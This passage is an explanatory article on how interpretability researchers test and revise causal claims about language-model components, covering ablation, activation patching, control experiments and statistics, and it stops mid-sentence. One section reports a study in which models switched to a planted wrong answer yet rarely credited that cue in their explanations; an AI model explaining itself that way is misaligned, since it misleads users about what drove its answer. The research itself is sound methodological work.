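# Revising causal claims in interpretability research when control experiments fail

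## What does an interpretability experiment claim when it says a component causes a behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what happens inside it. Engineers design a language model's training procedure, but nobody writes the computations the model learns. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares recovering these computations to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Many of the field's findings are claims that a particular part of a network causes a particular behaviour. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) points out that the word "mechanistic", in its narrow technical sense, commits a researcher to a causal claim of this kind, though many people now use it for any study of a model's internals.

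A causal claim can be false, or it can apply much more narrowly than its author supposed. To see how researchers discover either problem, we need to know what they change inside a model and what they measure afterwards.

### A simple picture of a transformer

A language model given the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" splits it into tokens, here roughly one per word, and computes a score for every token that might come next. Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token. At the start, each list represents only its own token. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to them. These changing lists are called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because the layers exchange information only through it.

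Two kinds of component add to the boards. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head working at the last word may "attend" to "Mary", meaning it gives that position a large weight, and copy information from there onto the last board. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, blocks of simple artificial neurons) work on each board separately. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each. After the last layer, the model converts the last board into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

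Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes an input. They change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, a researcher can replace one attention head's output and let the run continue.

### What researchers change, and what they only read

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, which is simple but arbitrary, since later layers may depend on the output's usual level and lose that too. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation uses the component's output from a run on another input. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement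 value, the output measure and the reference distribution as choices that affect the result and that researchers often leave unstated.

Activation patching gives finer control over which components an experiment finds. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Both are in English and lead up to a location, and only the landmark differs. A researcher who copies activations from one run to the other therefore finds the components that deal with the landmark, but misses those that would do the same for either prompt.

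Activations can be copied in either direction. In denoising, the researcher runs a "corrupted" prompt, one altered so that the behaviour disappears or the answer changes, and pastes in an activation from the "clean" prompt to see whether this restores the clean answer. In noising, also called resample ablation, the researcher pastes a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether this breaks the behaviour. Steering doesn't require a second prompt. The researcher picks a direction v and a strength α and replaces the activation h with h + αv.

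Linear probes and sparse autoencoders do not change the model's run. A linear probe is a simple classifier fitted to recorded activations to test whether they predict some property, such as the grammatical role of a word. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature, which people or other models label by looking at the texts on which it is active. The label rests on correlation until a researcher ablates the feature or steers with it.

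### Logit difference and recovery

The output is usually measured by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For the sentence above, that is logit(Mary) − logit(John). A component that raises the logits of all names equally leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure isolates the choice between the two names. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend it over probability, partly because probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely.

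To compare components, researchers put the result on a scale set by the two unpatched runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the clean prompt gives a logit difference of 4.0, so "Mary" is about 55 times as probable as "John". The corrupted prompt, which ends with "Mary gave a drink to", gives −1.0, so "John" is now more probable. The researcher reruns the corrupted prompt with one head's clean activation pasted in and gets 2.5. Recovery is (2.5 + 1.0) / (4.0 + 1.0) = 3.5 / 5.0 = 0.70. A recovery of 0 would mean that the patch did nothing, and a recovery of 1 would mean that it fully restored the clean logit difference.

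The formula does not justify reading 0.70 as "this head does 70% of the job". Heimersheim and Nanda note that a logit difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, with no gain for the right one. In the example, a patch that scrambled the model until it gave both names equal logits would produce a logit difference of 0 and a recovery of 0.20 without restoring anything. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

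### From "decodable" to "this is the mechanism"

Researchers use numbers like these to support claims of very different strength. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) ran a series of tests on attention heads in three language models. The results for one case, clock arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B, support some of these claims but not others.

The weakest claim is that some information can be decoded from a component's activations. A simple readout of the heads that Quirke selected in Qwen could tell which family of question a prompt belonged to with an accuracy between 0.77 and 0.91. This shows that the heads carry that information, but not that the model uses it, because some earlier computation may affect both the activations and the behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims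 to Generalise*. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable there, but not yet that the layer computes it.

Claiming that a component is necessary requires intervening on it. When Quirke zeroed five heads, the log-probability of the right answer to clock questions fell by 1.875, making the answer roughly six and a half times less probable. The largest drop for any other family of questions was 0.486. The heads therefore matter fairly selectively for clock questions, but the result doesn't identify what they contribute. Joshi and colleagues would also object to calling them "necessary". They reserve the word for a counterfactual about a particular input, backed by a model of what stays fixed, whereas in most papers it means only that removing the component hurt performance on average over some prompts.

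The next claim is repair, meaning that restoring a component's own clean activation undoes the damage caused by ablating it. Restoring the activation everywhere would undo the ablation by construction, so only partial restoration is informative. For the leading clock head, restoring the activation over the prompt repaired 0.82 of the damage, while restoring it over the answer repaired only 0.06. The model therefore needed that head while processing the question, but the head may serve some general function unrelated to clocks.

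Sufficiency is a stronger claim than repair, because denoising patches an activation into a run on a different prompt, and that activation has to carry the difference between the two prompts. But sufficiency does not imply necessity, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B, denoising A alone restores nothing, while noising A alone breaks the output. If either A or B is enough, denoising A restores the output and noising A alone changes nothing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves the same split for an idealised model, in which every single patch flips the decision and no single ablation does. High recovery from patching a late component may also be weak evidence of where the computation took place, because that component has already received clean input from everything before it.

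To claim specificity is to claim that the effect comes from the content the researcher named and would not follow from just any similar edit. A single intervention cannot show this without a comparison, however large its effect. Quirke moved the clock head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. As a specificity control, Quirke used an activation from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target, and the same score rose by 1.338. The patch had carried over broad context from the source prompt, not "addition" specifically. Statistical significance does not establish specificity either. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports an effect in Qwen3-8B that was clearly distinguishable from zero but missed its specificity threshold by one to two orders of magnitude.

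The strongest claim is that a set of components, connected in a particular way, is the mechanism by which the model produces the behaviour. The strictest definition that Saphra and Wiegreffe discuss requires the researcher to show a complete causal path from input to output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for four results: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used to find the circuit. Even these results don't show that the circuit is the only one, since others may produce the same outputs. Joshi and colleagues treat the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit" as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

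In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues coded 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They assigned verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to levels of causal strength, which takes judgement. They attributed the mismatch to unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

### A typical claim: the indirect object identification circuit

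In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022, published at ICLR 2023), Wang, Variengien and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task they called indirect object identification (IOI). Over 100,000 generated sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56.

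Their circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes, and they claim it implements a short algorithm: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-Inhibition Heads carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to "John". Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The other four classes support these steps, stand in for the Name Movers, or even make the right answer less likely.

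Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's effect only along chosen paths. Three heads stood out for their direct effect on the logits. These heads put the attended name among their top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, which is good evidence for the label "Name Mover". The researchers then applied path patching to the inputs of the Name Movers and found the four S-Inhibition Heads, and they found the heads that detect the repeated name by going back one more step.

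They then tested the whole circuit by mean-ablating every head outside it, using averages from sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's, a faithfulness of 87%. This figure is limited evidence on its own, because a smaller version of the circuit without the backup and negative heads scored comparably well. Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria. Completeness requires that the circuit and the full model still match when the same heads are removed from both. Minimality requires that every head make some difference. Every head met this criterion, though some changed the logit difference by as little as 1% of its original value.

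The circuit fell short on completeness. It passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the whole effect they were explaining. The circuit also contained a real example of the OR gate problem. When the researchers knocked out all the Name Movers, the most important heads in the circuit, eight "backup" heads took over the copying and the logit difference fell by only 5%, so the Name Movers were barely necessary by the plain ablation test.

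The paper also includes a good control. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, an extra mention of "Mary" should make it more likely to prefer the wrong name. It did so 23% of the time when a sentence with that extra mention was added. When the added sentence mentioned "John" in the same position instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the errors were not caused simply by adding a sentence.

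Wang and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their evidence. They did not intervene on MLP layers in the main experiments, although removing every MLP after the first layer destroyed the behaviour, and they lacked time for some of the checks they wanted to run on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. All the sentences came from 15 templates. Later tests of the circuit showed how much the results depend on method. Zhang and Nanda, for example, found that two ways of corrupting the prompt identified different heads. The original evidence supports the claim that the circuit reproduces most of one behaviour, on one family of sentences, under one kind of ablation. Later controls called into question the further claim that this circuit is how GPT-2 small does the task.

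### Four kinds of revision

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe reverse engineering as a cycle in which researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does, and then test the proposal. When the test fails, they write, researchers must improve either the split or the proposal. In published work, this revision can take four quite different forms.

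Correcting an error means fixing the experiment or the report of it. If a bug caused a mean ablation to use averages from the wrong prompts, the researchers would rerun the code and publish a new faithfulness score, and whether the claim held would depend on that score.

Narrowing a claim means concluding less from the same measurements. For example, Quirke's clock head still matters to the behaviour, and its activation still repairs most of the damage, but it is no longer claimed to carry a portable "addition" operation.

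Researchers sometimes replace a causal account with a better one. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. Component A may act on the output through B, or A may act directly while B boosts or dampens the result. A researcher who had published the first account would replace it with the second if path patching then revealed a direct connection between A and the output. This requires positive evidence for the new mechanism, which a failed control seldom supplies.

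Authors withdraw a claim when they stop making it in any form, and only they can withdraw it. A critic who shows that the evidence was inadequate has shown that the claim is "not established", but the component may still do what the authors said.

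## Which controls can overturn a causal claim, and what does each one hold fixed?

In the worked example above, pasting one attention head's clean activation into the corrupted run gave a recovery of 0.70. Suppose a researcher concludes that this head carries the identity of the repeated name. Part of the 0.70 may have nothing to do with names, because pasting almost any activation into a run disturbs it. To find out how much, the researcher runs a specificity control, a matched intervention without the claimed content, and subtracts its effect:

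specificity = target effect − control effect

If the control gives a recovery of 0.60, the specificity is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. The patch moved the output by 0.70 on the recovery scale, but only 0.10 of that counts as evidence about names. The control reproduces about 86% of the effect (0.60 / 0.70).

The choice of control determines how strongly the remaining 0.10 supports the causal claim. Each kind of control keeps some properties of the original intervention and removes others, so a claim can pass one control and fail another.

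| Control | What it keeps | What it removes | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction of equal norm | Site and length of the vector | Any relation to the model's activations | Any push of this size changes the output |
| Direction matched to the activation covariance | Site, length, and the pattern in which activations usually vary | Any relation to the labels | Any push along commonly used directions changes the output |
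| Direction fitted on shuffled labels | Site, data and fitting procedure | The pairing of labels with examples | The procedure yields an effective direction whatever the labels |
| Components matched on layer and general importance | Number, layer, kind and importance | The claimed role | Removing any equally important components does the same damage |
| Neutral or differently labelled donor | Components, positions and prompt format | The claimed value | Any foreign activation moves the output |
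| Randomly initialized network | Architecture, inputs and method of analysis | Everything learned in training | The method finds an explanation in any network |

### Controls for a direction

A random direction is the easiest control to make. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of steering models towards declining to answer, makes one in the usual way, by drawing each coordinate from a normal distribution and rescaling the vector to length 1. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between such a vector and any fixed direction typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. With a few thousand dimensions the two are therefore almost perpendicular, and in Qwen3-4B the cosines were about 0 ± 0.02. If the researcher steers with both vectors at the same strength and only the fitted one changes the behaviour, the length of the added vector cannot explain the change, though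 the label on the fitted direction may still be wrong.

Random directions are also weak controls. A model's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a random vector mostly points along directions where they vary little. For a stricter test, the researcher measures the covariance of the activations (how each pair of coordinates varies together) and draws the control from a normal distribution with the same covariance, so that it tends to lie along directions where the activations vary a lot.

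Neither control accounts for how the researcher found the direction, but a shuffled-label control does. Suppose a researcher computes a "refusal direction" by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. For the control, they randomly reassign the "harmful" and "harmless" labels among the same prompts and repeat the subtraction. If the resulting direction also makes the model refuse, the effect did not come from harmfulness. When the fit is a simple difference of averages over many prompts, shuffling the labels is roughly equivalent to a covariance-matched draw. With more complex fits, the two controls can give sharply different results, as in the planted-cue experiment described below.

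### Controls for components and donors

The natural comparison for a claim about attention heads is with other heads from the same layers. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on a copying task in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and must supply the fourth. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the examples and measured their effects on the other half. Zeroing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, making the word about a third less probable. For the control, Huang replaced each chosen head with an unchosen one from the same layer and repeated this 1,000 times. The replacements had an average effect of 0.051, and none of the 1,000 draws reached 0.412.

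That result could also arise if the five heads matter for everything the model does. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly identical in the two halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.974), so heads picked for their large effects in one half were almost certain to have larger effects than randomly chosen heads in the other. To check for general importance, Huang subtracted the damage the same heads caused on an unrelated arithmetic task. The remaining difference was 0.139, and about 8% of random sets of heads did at least as well. In a larger rerun, the difference shrank to 0.056, and 27% of random sets did at least as well. The evidence supports the claim that these heads matter for copying in GPT-2 small, but not that they matter specifically for copying. In the smaller DistilGPT2, the selected heads also passed the specificity test.

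A researcher can also match the controls on importance directly, or build controls meant to do general damage. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, did both for heads that attend to images in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes pictures as well as text. They measured how far the right answer's probability fell when a set of heads lost access to the picture. The drop was about 0.125 for the most necessary heads and at most 0.025 for sets chosen to be disruptive, including whole layers and random groups of 400 heads. The effect also remained when random heads were matched on how strongly they attend to the image. General damage is therefore a poor explanation for the result.

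SAE features need similar care because some are active almost everywhere. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ranked features by how often they fired, and all the resulting "most interpretable" features had "the" as their top token. The study then compared each feature with three others matched on firing rate and mean activation.

In activation patching, the donor is the run that supplies the pasted activation, and the control is a different donor, such as Quirke's same-operation donor described earlier. A donor with a different value of the claimed variable shares everything generic with the original donor, so only the difference between their effects is evidence about the variable. A neutral donor contains no value of the variable. Its prompt should have the same number of tokens as the original, because otherwise the researcher pastes activations into the wrong positions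 and measures the effect of the misalignment.

### Randomly initialized networks

The controls so far compare interventions within one trained model. Another approach is to run the whole analysis on a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, and some still looked plausible after the researchers randomized the classifier's weights. Hewitt and Liang similarly argued in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that researchers should compare a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a control task of matched complexity. If the probe does equally well on both, its accuracy may reflect the probe's flexibility.

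*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this reasoning to interpretability as a whole. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis tested many spots in the brain without correcting for their number, it found some that predicted the emotions in the photographs. Probing, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and some causal methods have produced plausible explanations of random neural networks.

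The paper argues that the score an interpretability method gives its explanation, such as a probe's accuracy, depends partly on the architecture, the inputs and the flexibility of the method. Random guessing involves none of these, so even a large gap between the score and chance doesn't show that training created the structure. Running the method on a network with the same architecture and random weights holds all three fixed and removes only what the model learned. The paper therefore recommends randomizing the weights many times, rerunning the entire method each time, and checking where the trained network's score falls among the resulting scores.

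The paper reports three such tests, each with 100 randomized networks. In the first, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the layers of the language model BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomized versions. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers beat the control. The other layers can still contain this information, but much of it is available from the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers, so a successful probe there isn't evidence that the model computed anything.

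The third test concerned a claim that language models represent geography. Probes predicted the coordinates of places from activations in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the control kept the trained word embeddings (each token's starting list of numbers) and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone gave an R² (the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe accounts for) of about 0.45, and random layers reduced it to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better, and by the end of the network the gap was far too large to be due to chance. The results therefore still support the claim that training builds up a spatial representation, but most of what the probe reads was already in the embeddings. If the researchers had randomized the embeddings too, they could not have separated the embeddings' contribution from that of the later layers.

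The paper calls beating a random network a low bar. When two pathways are each enough to produce a behaviour, a circuit containing either one passes the usual faithfulness test, and comparison with random networks doesn't help choose between them. The control works well for methods that search for an explanation and score it, but it is less useful for testing a claim that ablating a certain head destroys a certain behaviour, since a random network doesn't have the behaviour to begin with.

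### How many controls are enough?

Comparing against a single random control can mislead. In a second test, Kadir and Sonntag forced sets of 100 heads to attend to one part of a picture and scored how far the answer followed. Random sets from the same layers scored between −0.34 and +0.84. Two earlier papers had each compared their chosen heads with only one random set. With that much variation, the same heads could have looked impressive or useless depending on which set was drawn.

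With K controls, the researcher can rank the target among them:

p = (1 + number of controls at least as large as the target) / (K + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the target itself. If nothing distinguishes the target from the controls, it is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 results, so it comes first with probability 1/(K + 1). With 20 controls, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, however large the target effect is. If one control matches the target, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095.

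*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 controls are enough to get a p-value below the conventional 0.05, but this holds only for a single test. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads and used a correction that multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, so with 20 controls the lowest possible result would have been 12/21, or 0.57. They drew 250 controls for their two leading sets, which lowers the minimum to 12/251, or 0.048. Both sets beat all 250 on the necessity test, but none of the 12 sets convincingly beat its controls when the researchers steered attention.

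Statistical significance doesn't establish specificity. If the recovery of 0.70 were compared with 1,000 controls that all fell between 0.58 and 0.62, p would be 0.001, but specificity would be only about 0.10.

### Searching as widely as the researcher did

The rank test assumes that the researcher chose the target before looking at the results, but people often test every component and report the best one. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads mattered and the researcher tested each at the 5% level, about seven would pass by chance. If the tests were also independent, at least one head would pass over 99.9% of the time. Comparing the best head with a single random head, or even with 1,000 random heads taken one at a time, does not correct for this selection.

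A fair test compares the best-scoring head with the best-scoring heads from shuffled data. The researcher shuffles the labels, scores all 144 heads, keeps the best score, and repeats this K times. The best score on the real labels then has to rank highly among those K scores. If the researcher also tried several layers, steering strengths or output measures, each repetition has to include them all. The dead-salmon test does this when it reruns the entire method on every randomized network.

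Measuring the effect on new data is often simpler. In *What Would Falsify It?*, for example, erasing a direction in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect of +0.0018 on the questions used to settle the design, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. That result alone would have looked like a real effect, but on fresh questions the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

Other controls are statistical corrections. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that ordinary confidence intervals are too optimistic for the best of K candidates and suggests, as the simplest remedy, dividing the permitted error rate by K. That correction becomes severe with thousands of SAE features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses "knockoffs", artificial copies that imitate how the real features vary together but have no connection of their own to the label. A real feature counts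 as a discovery only if it does sufficiently better than its copy, and the method limits the expected share of false discoveries, to 10% in the paper's example. Features that pass would still need an intervention to support a causal claim.

### Positive controls and the size of the edit

A control can also fail to reveal an effect because the experiment doesn't work, which positive controls help rule out. In the name example, the researcher could copy the entire residual stream at the last word, after the last layer, from the clean run into the corrupted one. The recovery has to be exactly 1 because the model computes its output from this alone, so any other number means there is a bug. Passing this check doesn't show that the experiment could detect a small effect. To test that, the researcher needs to try the experiment on a known effect of about the expected size.

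Huang found a bug of this kind in existing code. The code was supposed to zero one attention head, but it acted after the model had mixed all the heads in a layer, so it removed a slice of the mixture instead. The effects it measured had almost no correlation (0.057) with those of a correct ablation, and the five "most important" heads were entirely different. Any comparison with random heads in that code would have compared one wrong intervention with another. Huang's corrected version includes a test that it zeroes the requested head and nothing else.

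Even when the code is correct, erasing two directions of length 1 can change an activation by very different amounts. Steering adds αv to an activation, so the edit has length α for every direction v of length 1. Erasing replaces h with h − (h·v)v, so the size of the edit is |h·v|, which depends on how much of the activation already lay along v. If an activation has length 100 in 2,500 dimensions, a random direction typically captures about 100/√2,500 = 2 of it, while a fitted direction might capture 20. The fitted direction's edit would then be ten times larger, which alone could explain a larger effect. Researchers can account for this by recording the size of the edit each intervention actually made and reporting the ratio.

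### A planted cue with a known effect

*What Would Falsify It?*, by Arshia Eftekharizadeh, combines most of these controls in one study. It tests whether a language model, when explaining an answer it has already given, uses whatever caused that answer. To create a known cause, Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to the start of each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The sentence said that a domain expert had settled on a particular option, which was always wrong. This raised the rate at which models chose that option by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 64 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65 in Qwen3-8B. Their explanations credited the expert in only 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of cases, respectively.

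When a model's explanation doesn't mention the cue, we can't tell from the text whether the model ignored the cue while explaining or used it without saying so. Eftekharizadeh therefore compared two versions of each explanation prompt. The answer was the same in both, but the cue named a different wrong option in each (X or X′). An effect of 1 means that an intervention shifted the model's next-token probabilities as far as actually changing the cue would.

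Eftekharizadeh first used attribution to score 476 components of Qwen3-1.7B. The 24 highest-scoring components had 2.42 times the effect of random components matched on layer and kind. On a separate group of questions, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the preset limit of 2, and the effect was also too small relative to its spread. The framework also calls for matching components on general importance, but the experiment matched only layer and kind, so passing would not have ruled out general importance as the explanation. As a positive control, Eftekharizadeh applied the same procedure to the computation that produced the answer, with a more explicit cue. It found 24 components that recovered 91% of the cue's effect, at 2.85 times the random baseline, so the procedure could evidently localize a large effect. But when Eftekharizadeh scored the whole output sequence instead of one position, the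 ratio dropped to 1.28 even in this control, and one random component reproduced 104% of the effect.

The next test copied activations from the answering run into the explaining run. This moved the output by 0.194, which looks like a fifth of the cue's full effect. A donor whose cue named the other option moved it by 0.189. Splitting the result into a shared part and a part that depends on the cue gives:

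generic part = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 ≈ 0.192

cue-specific part = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 ≈ −0.003

Eftekharizadeh traced the generic effect to misaligned positions. With a neutral prefix of the right length, the difference between donors was −0.0017 (interval −0.041 to +0.022). A sham donor, whose cue recommended a nonexistent option, produced a generic effect about ten times as large as the one in the corrected experiment and no detectable cue-specific effect.

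The most demanding test intervened on directions in the model's activations. Activations for the same question under cues X and X′ share everything that comes from the question, so subtracting one from the other leaves mainly the difference between the two options. Eftekharizadeh fitted these differences on four fifths of the questions and predicted the rest with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97 in the three models. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer using only this R², measured on a separate set of questions, without considering whether an intervention worked there. The intervention either erased the activation's component along the fitted direction or replaced it with the value it takes under the other cue. The controls were covariance-matched directions and directions from the same fit with scrambled option labels, each drawn with three random seeds.

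In Qwen3-1.7B, neither intervention had a detectable effect. The strongest result came from Llama-3.2-3B, where the direction had an R² of 0.95 and erasing it had an effect of 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of a real change of cue. This was larger than the effect of the covariance-matched direction with all three seeds, but directions fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of it. Their edits were 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the real one, so edit size doesn't explain the result. The claim failed Eftekharizadeh's criterion, fixed before the test, which required the control to reproduce less than half of the effect even at the upper end of the confidence interval.

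The percentages make the failure look more complete than it is. Subtracting the control still leaves an effect of 0.0007 to 0.0011, and its interval excluded zero with two of the three seeds. The scrambled control may also be somewhat too strict. Its directions are weighted sums of the same differences between cues, so they can still point partly towards whatever distinguishes the options, and erasing them may remove some real information about the cue. Eftekharizadeh calls the comparison a stress test for a separate reason: scrambling also changes which pairs of options the fit compares. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these interventions did not establish use of the cue.

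A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, later went through the same procedure and met the criterion for one of the two interventions. Replacing the component along the cue direction had an effect of 0.00047. The scrambled directions reproduced only 16 to 23 percent of that effect, and the covariance-matched directions reproduced even less. The model met the criterion against both controls with all three seeds.

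The first of Eftekharizadeh's two caveats about the pass is that the edit along the cue direction was roughly three times as large as the scrambled edits and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched ones. If effects grew in proportion to edit size, scrambled edits of equal size would reproduce about 40 to 65 percent of the effect, a range that includes the limit. Eftekharizadeh chose not to rescale anything after seeing the results, so this estimate is only a rough guide to how fragile the pass is.

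The other caveat is that changing the cue changed two things: which option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the answer under discussion. That answer stayed at X, so a cue naming X agreed with it and a cue naming X′ contradicted it. The model may have responded only to the disagreement. To tell these apart, a new experiment would have to change which option the expert names while keeping agreement with the answer constant.

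## Why can the sign or size of an effect change with the method?

The result for Llama-3.2-1B might have been different if the edits had been equal in size. Other choices that look like technicalities matter far more. Two groups can study the same component, make no arithmetic errors, and still report effects of very different sizes or even opposite signs, as has happened with induction heads (attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text) and repetition. When results disagree like this, a claim may be false, it may hold under only one method, or its author may have left out a condition that readers need.

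### What replaces the ablated activation

Wang and colleagues' faithfulness figure of 87% for the IOI circuit depends on how they removed the rest of the model. They mean-ablated whole heads and kept the circuit's heads only at the token positions where the circuit uses them. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied these choices for the same circuit. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and the difference was clear for whole heads. Ignoring token positions also lowered the score, while ablating individual connections between components instead of whole heads raised it. Some methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. A negative score means the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit.

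The most awkward result was a median well over 100% when connections were cut at the circuit's own token positions. This test best matches the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues, who described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions. A score over 100% means that the circuit alone favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the parts left out must, on balance, work against the right answer. An account of how GPT-2 small arrives at its actual logit difference has to include them. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) likewise reports a circuit, made of SAE features, whose logit difference was 3.48 times the full model's.

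Mean and resample ablation differ because an average mostly erases information, while an activation from another prompt adds information of its own. Miller and colleagues tested a "Sports Players" circuit in Pythia-2.8B, where the task is to name which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the entire model reduced accuracy to about 33%, the same as guessing. Resample-ablating it reduced accuracy to 0%, because every replacement activation came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. Miller and colleagues don't count this against the original researchers, who wanted to find where the model recalls the fact and had not claimed a full circuit.

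Which components belong in a circuit can also depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resample ablation preserves it, because the positions are the same in every input, so the connection can be left out. An earlier evaluation had treated the zero-ablation circuit as correct and penalized three search algorithms that used resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead treated the resample-ablation circuit as correct and had all three algorithms rank connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

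They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Researchers should use zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include whatever makes the model predict that a name comes next, but mean ablation is better for studying how the model picks the right name, given that a name comes next.

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict*, a web page that defines a grade for refuted interpretability claims, uses stronger language. It calls the sufficiency of the IOI circuit "disconfirmed" under ablations that respect the input distribution, but accepts that the circuit is sufficient under mean ablation. The second claim is sound, and readers need to know that the 87% figure depends on that method. "Disconfirmed" fits only the broader claim that the circuit is sufficient under any reasonable ablation, and Miller and colleagues' own conclusion is about the metric. The page also lists the necessity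 of the circuit's components as established, which is hard to reconcile with the 5% drop that Wang and colleagues saw after removing every Name Mover.

### Corrupted prompts and output measures

Activation patching results similarly depend on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda ran two corruptions on the same tasks and identified different heads with each. One adds random noise to the embedding of a crucial token, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. In the IOI task, they added it to the second mention of the repeated name. The other corruption swaps the token for a different one, which leaves an ordinary sentence with its own right answer. For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts with equal length and different answers, so that each prompt could serve as the corrupted version of its partner.

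Replacing one name with another tests which heads distinguish between names. Adding noise may also break computations that need a recognisable name, and it can push the model into states that no real text produces. The claim "this head matters for indirect object identification (IOI)" is therefore incomplete without the type of corruption used, and lists of important heads found with different corruptions can differ without either being wrong.

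The output measure can also change the sign. Suppose a patch raises the right answer's logit by 0.5 and the wrong answer's by 0.8. The component appears to help if we measure only the right answer's logit, but the logit difference has fallen by 0.3. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that probability exaggerates effects near a threshold and compresses them elsewhere. With two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −0.5 to 0.5 moves the right answer's probability from 0.38 to 0.62, while raising it from 4 to 5 moves the probability from 0.982 to 0.993. The change in logits is the same, but the change in probability is about 22 times larger in the first case. A ranking of heads by their effect on probability may therefore reflect how close the logit difference was to zero on each prompt.

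### Compensation by other components

Suppose an attention head adds 2.0 to the right answer's logit. A researcher removes it, and backup heads that had been contributing nothing now add 2.3:

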